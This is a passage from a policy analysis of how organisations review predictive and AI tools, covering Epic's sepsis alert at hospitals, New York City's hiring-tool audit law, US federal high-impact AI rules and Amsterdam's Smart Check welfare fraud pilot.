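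Even so, at least 74% of the flagged visits in each evaluation did not involve sepsis. The AUROC figures may also overstate how useful the model would be on a ward. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and a model can fairly easily give a low sepsis score to someone with, for example, a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

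Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a bigger difference when they changed the method of counting. Most studies check whether a patient's highest score passed the threshold. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with alerts as they come. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24.

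Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it first goes off, to spare staff repeated alerts. Simulating an eight-hour mute reduced AUROC further, to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, and doing so would probably have improved these results.

Many hospitals were slow to replace the original model. Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, compared with 95 on the new version. Michigan Medicine used the original for live alerts until it switched in about November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results. Its managers may have reviewed the evidence and decided that a poor alert was better than none. But a published study showing that an approved model misses two thirds of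 cases is an obvious reason to review it again, and a committee that keeps such a model should record why.

### What a committee could have learned before approval

A committee considering the alert in 2018 would have had Epic's documents, which the Michigan researchers criticised as confidential and not peer-reviewed. Epic says its customers have "complete transparency" into the model. If so, a careful committee could have found two of the problems by reading how Epic decided which patients had sepsis and checking whether the score used treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis.

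The committee could not have learned from the documents how well the model would work on its own patients. A study of nine hospitals in one US network found AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 for the same version of the model. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

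Alert thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, possibly without anyone noticing.

A hospital can answer these questions with a silent test before the model affects any patient. It runs the model on current patients, stores the scores where staff cannot see them, and compares them with later diagnoses. The test need not take long at a large hospital. Michigan Medicine had about 3,600 stays and 240 sepsis cases in an average month. With a true AUROC of 0.63, one month of data would have given a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.67, enough to rule out Epic's lowest figure of 0.76. A small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month would need most of a year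 to collect 100 cases, so it might do better pooling data with similar hospitals.

Mass General Brigham tested the second version this way before considering it for clinical use. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past visits, then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones at nine hospitals between March and August 2024. At a threshold of 9, the alert would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would also have flagged 21% of visits, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. A committee can ask the head of nursing whether there are enough staff to respond to that many alerts.

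The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tried three standard definitions and got AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. A committee should choose its definition before it sees the results, because otherwise supporters of the tool could pick the most flattering one.

A silent test cannot show whether doctors will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit. To find out, the committee could first approve the alert for a few wards and measure how quickly patients get antibiotics, much as MetroHealth did.

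### How hospital committees work now

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model based on systematic review* describes interviews at academic medical centres that identified three ways hospitals organise these decisions: well-defined, emerging and "interpersonal". The interpersonal arrangement presumably depends on a few people who know whom to ask. Mount Sinai's AI Review Board and CommonSpirit's committee are among the more formal arrangements.

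A formal committee would have had options short of refusing the sepsis alert outright. It could have restricted the alert to the emergency department, sent the warnings to a dedicated team, or approved it on condition that a silent test went well.

Some committees sort tools partly by supplier. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes a health system that gives applications from "known and trusted vendors" a quick review and higher-risk tools a comprehensive one. This saves time, and a familiar supplier may well have better security and support. But Epic is one of the suppliers American hospitals know best, and they could not have judged from its reputation how well its sepsis model would work. A safer rule would be to use the supplier's record to shorten the security checks but still test any model that affects treatment.

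The best national figures on local testing come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers from hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Evaluation | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
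|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The columns for all or most models are more informative, because the others would include a hospital that tested only one model out of 20. Those columns show improvement in one year, especially on bias. Still, in 2024 more than four in ten of these hospitals did not report checking most of their models for bias.

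The survey asked specifically about tests on data from the hospital or its health system, as Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) explain in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. It did not ask how thorough the tests were, so a hospital could answer yes whether it had run a six-month silent trial or spent an afternoon checking results in a spreadsheet. About half of hospitals responded. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, but 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

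Two thirds of the hospitals said a committee or task force for predictive AI was responsible for evaluation, and 60% named department leaders. Three quarters named more than one group, which could mean that there are several layers of checking or that each group assumes another has done the work.

Small and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI. Those that did use it tested it less often than large hospitals and hospitals in chains, even though a model developed at a few big medical centres may not suit their patients.

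*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their records supplier. These figures don't show whether testing has kept pace with adoption.

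Committees will also find generative tools harder to test. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with a diagnosis. An AI-drafted note can leave out an allergy, invent a symptom or record the wrong dose, and no single accuracy figure would describe all of these mistakes.

### Reviewing failures case by case

Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons and other doctors review individual deaths and complications to work out what went wrong and what to change, without trying to assign blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for errors and near misses that involve AI.

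Under the proposal, a clinician who notices a problem would record the tool's input and output, what a safe answer would have been, and what staff did next. Someone would then preserve the evidence, including the software version and logs, because a supplier may update the tool before anyone can reproduce the error. A group with clinical, technical and safety expertise would review the case and assign a corrective action to a named person with a deadline.

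The group would classify each case in four parts. One of the paper's examples involves methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can be very dangerous if taken daily:

- **Trigger:** The medication history was incomplete, and the patient's pill bottle gave a daily dose.
- **Mechanism:** The AI tool accepted the dose on the bottle and did not recognise the danger.
- **Clinical pathway:** The tool recommended an unsafe refill, which could have caused severe harm if a clinician had accepted it.
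- **Corrective action:** The hospital adds an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills.

Separating the mechanism from the trigger helps because the same weakness could cause problems with other drugs. If the hospital corrected only this patient's record, the tool might accept the next wrong label too.

There is little evidence yet that the method works. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. But both reviewers had co-written the paper, and the cases were fairly clear-cut. Real cases will often have missing logs and several plausible causes. Mui and colleagues treat missing logs as a weakness that the hospital should fix, which seems right, since a committee can make approval conditional on suppliers keeping logs.

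Mui and colleagues want the reviews to feed into a hospital's existing governance. The simplest way would be to send each finding to the committee that approved the tool, which would re-review the tool after serious or repeated findings. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon, and the review finds that a false alarm at 6 a.m. had muted the alert until 2 p.m. The committee could shorten the mute or let a sharply rising score override it. It could also check whether other approved alerts have the same setting.

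However, case review depends on someone noticing that the AI was involved. A nurse may report a bizarre recommendation but is unlikely to report an alert that never appeared. The sepsis model missed 1,709 cases at Michigan Medicine, more than five a day, and most of them probably looked like ordinary sepsis to the ward staff. To find such failures, a hospital would have to start with sepsis patients rather than staff reports. Each month it could take every sepsis death and a few other sepsis cases chosen at random, and check the model's scores in the hours before a doctor first suspected sepsis.

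## Who decides whether a system needs review: New York hiring tools and US federal agencies

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis alert on their own patients only if someone first recognised that it needed testing. Laws that require AI reviews also depend on someone first deciding that a system needs one, and they often leave that decision to the organisation that wants to use the system. New York City did this with hiring software, and the US government did something similar with its own AI.

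### New York's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

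The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) issued to implement the law, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is 0.84 for Black applicants here. US discrimination regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a claim under other laws.

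The statutory definition, which Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in an employment decision. DCWP's rule narrows that last phrase to employers that do one of three things:

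- rely on the output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision

Coverage therefore depends on how recruiters use the software as well as on the software itself. If two employers buy the same ranking program, the law may cover only one of them because the other's recruiters give more weight to work experience than to the program's ranking. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

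### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), looked for the audits a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits.

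The study does not show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software, or may have decided that its software is exempt. It may be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where applicants are unlikely to find it. It may also have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

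If only the 18 employers that posted audits were using covered tools, then every employer that needed to publish an audit did so. If 200 employers were using them, only 9% complied. The students would have found the same 18 audits in both cases.

Researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

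The published audits were very favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish it. Employers have a strong incentive to read the definition narrowly, because if they consider their tool exempt, they avoid paying for an audit and publishing figures that a rejected applicant could use in court.

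### What the city checked

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's web page on the law, invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But applicants can report this only if they know the employer used a tool, and an employer that considers its tool exempt has no reason to notify them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their firm advises employers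 on AI audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving, for example, the auditors' independence, the data they used and where employers posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

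All 32 companies had published audits, so these reviews covered only employers that had acted as if the law might apply. Even a perfect review of those companies would have missed any employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first argument is weak because most of the test complaints had been misrouted. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It promised clearer complaint instructions, more technical advice and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. However, it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

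Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could and rarely did. If the auditors are right, the department could ask employers how they decided their tools were exempt. Such questioning has become more plausible since the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement across the department, which has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine.

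### High-impact AI in federal agencies

The federal government also lets the user of a system make the first judgement, but it requires more documentation. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum officials call M-25-21, set the rules. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

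AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health, safety or access to a job. Having a person make the final decision does not automatically exempt it. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for their decision or action. These uses include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs.

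An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer does not have to approve the explanation but can reverse the decision at any time. OMB can ask to see the explanation, and the agency must generally publish a summary of it.

If a use is high-impact, the agency must test it and assess its effects before deployment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer people a way to appeal and give feedback where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI.

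The chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, even though a pilot can affect people. A rule that applied only at public launch would leave a similar gap for models that a developer already uses internally.

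An official who wants to avoid the requirements can do so more easily by having a use classified as not high-impact than by getting a waiver. A waiver needs a decision from the chief AI officer and lifts only the practices it names, while a less senior official can decide that a use is not high-impact, which lifts all of them. That decision can also mean that the use is not listed individually in the agency's reporting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to individually list high-impact uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI, but not all other uses.

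### What the inventories show

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, excluding the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They classed 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact. Another 110 fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

The share varies enormously between agencies, as the counts in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* show:

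| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this variation makes sense, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and NASA said that most of its AI is still in research. It is harder to see why a health department with 447 AI uses would have only two with this label, though the totals alone cannot show that any particular label is wrong.

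The definition narrowed in 2025. The previous administration's rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, even if it was not the principal basis. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of the earlier high-risk uses in the new category and downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also moved eight uses that had not been high-risk into the new category.

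Agencies report their own inventories, and the quality has been a problem for years. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. The size of the recent growth in federal AI use is also uncertain. Brookings put the increase from 2024 to 2025 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105% because it started from a lower total for 2024.

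Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and gave no answer for 317. Some of the 445 were not yet in operation. An agency that left an answer blank may still have the safeguard, but outsiders cannot check.

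### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared agencies' inventories after the deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard information for 90 high-impact uses in operation and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The State Department had retired a pilot. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, but did not give a number. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updates.

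NASA said its one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, although its inventory showed the independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, so those products no longer had to follow the required practices.

Few agencies were using waivers. FedScoop described one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the Energy Department had classed this tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. There is no government-wide count of uses that agencies stopped because of the deadline. The inventory lists 314 retired uses, but an agency may retire software for many other reasons.

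### One tool with two descriptions

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for a job, half from men and half from women, and its recruiters have time to read 60. The hiring manager proposes software that compares each résumé with the job description and "ranks applicants", with recruiters reading the top 60. The manager then rewrites the proposal to say that the software "organises application files" into three folders and recruiters "make every decision", but the first folder contains the same 60 people.

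The new wording should not be enough to avoid New York's law, because DCWP's rule treats both ranking résumés and sorting them into categories as simplified outputs. Software that only converts résumés from one file format to another is exempt.

The claim about recruiters matters more. If they give the folder no more weight than work experience and never use it to overrule another judgement, the law does not apply. But if they open only the first folder, the employer has rejected the other 540 applicants based on the software's output alone, without anyone reading their résumés, so the law should cover the tool.

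A bias audit might then find a problem. If the first folder holds 36 men and 24 women, the selection rates are 12% and 8%, and the impact ratio is 0.67. The employer might never calculate that ratio under the second description.

A federal agency using the same tool would have to presume it was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for screening applicants. An official could try to rebut that presumption by writing that hiring managers make every decision. That statement could accurately describe the final interviews but omit what happened to the 540.

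A reviewer could settle much of this by asking for a log of the files recruiters opened, since the same sentence on a form can be accurate at one employer and misleading at another. If the recruiters read all 600 files and chose people from every folder, the second description may be fair and the exemption justified.

### Gaming, disagreement and vague rules

The manager is gaming the scope if they change the description to avoid an audit while knowing that recruiters will use the software in the same way. Earlier drafts could reveal this, as could a budget request that projects savings of hundreds of hours of reading when the review form describes the tool as a minor aid. In the JPMorgan case, investigators had emails about why traders wanted a new model. Neither the New York studies nor the federal inventories contain comparable evidence of motive, so it would be wrong to count the 110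 federal exemptions as cases of gaming.

Relabelling a system around a deadline deserves a closer look, but it can also correct a mistake. Copilot for Microsoft 365 may have been mislabelled originally. It is a general office assistant, and no important decision seems to depend on it unless staff use it for something like choosing whom to hire.

People can also disagree in good faith about the same facts. The uses that the Justice Department downgraded included tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. If agents read every report, an official could reasonably argue that any action is based on the agents' judgement. A critic could reply that the software affects which threat they read about first, which matters a great deal if one of them is urgent.

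Sometimes the rule itself is hard to apply. New York's test depends on whether an output has more weight than any other criterion, but few recruiters assign weights to what they read. A recruiter who sees the label "strong match" before opening a résumé may not know how much it influenced her. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that "principal basis" may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

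Evidence such as logs and earlier drafts helps against gaming but does little to fix a vague rule. That takes clearer wording and examples, such as DCWP's example about file conversion. When people honestly disagree about how to classify a system, someone outside the project could decide. M-25-21 already requires an independent reviewer, but only after an agency has classed a use as high-impact. Meta product teams that complete their own privacy questionnaires have a similar influence over how much scrutiny follows.

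### The case for leaving some uses out

Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would bring in many more systems. A good argument against reviewing everything is that, without more staff, reviewers would have less time for each system. If a full review took 40 hours, reviewing all 3,611 federal uses would take about 144,000 hours, or a year's work for 80 people. The 445 high-impact uses would need about ten people. Without the extra 70, a tool that helps decide who gets medical care might receive as little attention as one that transcribes meetings. Some US research ethics boards ran into this problem and spent only a minute or two on each study.

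Reviews also delay useful projects. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and identified a risk-averse culture as one of the obstacles to adopting AI. Requiring a long assessment for every spell checker would add to those obstacles and protect almost nobody.

But an agency can leave low-risk uses out of full review and still check that they are low-risk. A small independent team could read all 110 rebuttals. The other 3,056 uses, which have neither label, are too many to read in full, but the team could examine 100 at random. If three of those should have been labeled high-impact, the best estimate would be about 90 such uses across the government, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20 to 260. Like auditors of Meta's questionnaires, the team would need to look beyond the original descriptions, for example by talking to the staff who use each system.

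## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: reviewed, piloted and stopped

Amsterdam consulted privacy officials, outside experts and representatives of welfare recipients about its welfare fraud model, Smart Check. It also tested the model for bias and tried it on a limited number of real applications. The city then stopped the project because it could not show that the model did not discriminate. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

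When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay money the applicant badly needs. In 2019 the city began designing a model to replace the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients must repay any benefits they were not entitled to.

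An earlier national system had helped to produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore chose a model whose calculations people can inspect. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, saw a danger in this because a model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them.

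### Who reviewed the model

| Reviewer or check | Result | Power to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| City's data protection officer | Approved | Advised and supervised |
| Personal Data Commission, a panel of outside experts | Approved | Advised |
| Deloitte, a consulting firm | Approved | Advised, under a €35,000 contract |
| Data-protection and human-rights assessments | Identified risks, safeguards and remaining risks | None of their own |
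| City's bias tests | Found that the first model wrongly flagged more migrants and men | Strong in practice, because the team expected cancellation if it could not fix the bias |
| Participation Council, representing welfare recipients | Called for the project to end | Advised |
| Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate | Criticised the project, then advised the city to stop | Advised |
| Elected city council | Learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start | Nobody asked it to vote beforehand |

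Gemeente Amsterdam's *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam 2021* (2021) allowed city officials to overrule the Personal Data Commission if they gave reasons and reported them to the city's executive. If the commission disagreed with the data protection officer, the officer's advice took precedence. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, has reported that the national privacy regulator doubted this officer's independence, because the same person apparently helped to write the privacy policy and then checked it. The regulator's concern was about the post in general, not Smart Check.

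The commission's advice may also have come after the pilot began. *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025) dates the advice to May 2023. The city says the pilot started in April, but Lighthouse Reports says live use of the model began in June.

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more, but did not persuade it. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists two further objections: that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms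 on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city continued the project, but removed age and other variables that might cause bias and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right that no redesign would have satisfied them, but the council had objected to scoring applicants at all, and improving the variables did not address that objection.

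### One model, several measures of fairness

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts found that the first model was biased. They had run it on about a year of recent applications, and specialists had rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The analysts also examined the caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

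These comparisons depend on how the city measured fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives percentages for the first model, which work out as follows for every 1,000 applications from each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that needed investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Applications the model flagged | 346 | 530 |
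| Wrongly flagged applications | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |
| Share of sound applications that the model flagged | 26% | 44% |

The city measured fairness by comparing the number of wrongly flagged people in each group with the size of the whole group. By this measure the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, at 177 against 137 for Dutch applicants. If the city had looked only at flagged applications, the model would have seemed unfair to Dutch applicants, because 40% of their flags were mistakes. The city rejected this measure as too focused on the model's efficiency. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is reasonable because an investigation can be so distressing.

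Even a model that met the city's standard could flag sound applications from one group more often than those from the other. Suppose the analysts had cut the wrong flags in the non-Dutch group from 177 to 137, the same as in the Dutch group. Only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applications were sound, so the model would still flag 34% of them, compared with 26% of sound Dutch applications. If the number of correct flags stayed the same, the share of non-Dutch flags that were wrong would also fall to 28%, further below the Dutch figure of 40%. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, no realistic model can be fair by every measure. The differences in the table may also be partly due to bias, because people decided which applications "needed investigation", and the city admitted that this judgement was subjective.

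The analysts corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse among sound applications. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and characteristics more common among migrants. The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

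The reweighting corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse afterwards. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city could have anticipated this problem, because an older scorecard used in Amsterdam had counted parenthood as a risk factor. De Zwart warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

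Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it judged applications better than staff did. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but it still contained both claims after an update in September 2025.

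### The live pilot

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023 and flagged 408 (26%). Çapkurt is a legal scholar at Leiden University and a vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission. Staff went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist, so a flag did not automatically lead to an investigation.

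The application form described the model and let applicants opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that they approved of it. Someone who needs money from the city may worry that opting out would look as if they had something to hide, or may not read that part of the form closely.

The bias had now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably far overestimated how many applications needed investigation. The city could have raised the score threshold for flagging an application,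 but that would not explain why the bias had reversed.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Çapkurt, citing the city's documents, writes that the model selected applications more effectively than staff. The pilot was poorly designed to settle this disagreement. The model replaced the caseworkers' first check, according to Lighthouse Reports, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers would have allowed a direct comparison.

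The pilot was also too small to measure bias precisely. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The 95% confidence interval would then range from women being 6% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 58% more likely, so the difference could be due to chance. "Inconclusive" is therefore a fair description of the result for men and women, though it gives no reassurance about the model.

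Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He said he did so because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended ending the pilot, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The elected council agreed with Groot Wassink's decision in April 2024.

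### The case that the process worked

In a staged pilot, an organization introduces a system in steps that each affect more people, and decides after each one whether to continue. Amsterdam first tested the model on applications where a mistake could not hurt anyone, then on a limited number where it could. The first stage exposed the bias against migrants. The second showed that the correction did not work reliably on new applicants, which neither Deloitte nor the privacy reviewers could have learned from documents. A hospital that tests a sepsis alert on its own patients can likewise learn what documents would not show.

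The city also acted on the result and stopped the project. De Koning and others had already spent years on the model and wanted roughly another year to improve it. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee. Groot Wassink had not built the model, and he would have had to defend it in public if it turned out to discriminate. JPMorgan's reviewers, by contrast, found faults in the bank's risk model but let traders use it before anyone had fixed them.

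The weakness was in the rule for stopping. As Çapkurt points out, nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so it is more useful to ask how much the city would accept. A more practical rule would set a limit before the pilot starts, for example that no group may be over 10% more likely than another to be wrongly flagged. On the same assumptions as before, the city would need about 11,000 applications to measure the difference between men and women that precisely, even if there were no true difference. Another year at the pilot's pace would have supplied perhaps 4,000 to 6,000. Testing for bias against a smaller group, such as migrant women with children, would take far longer. A city of Amsterdam's size could therefore hardly have settled De Zwart's concern about such groups by testing.

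Cancelling the model also returned applicants to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased. This is the best argument against treating the cancellation as a clear success, and it made Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, uncomfortable. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

### The case that the objectors were right from the start

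Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result. She said the council had opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. When the journalists asked about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always complained about that too.

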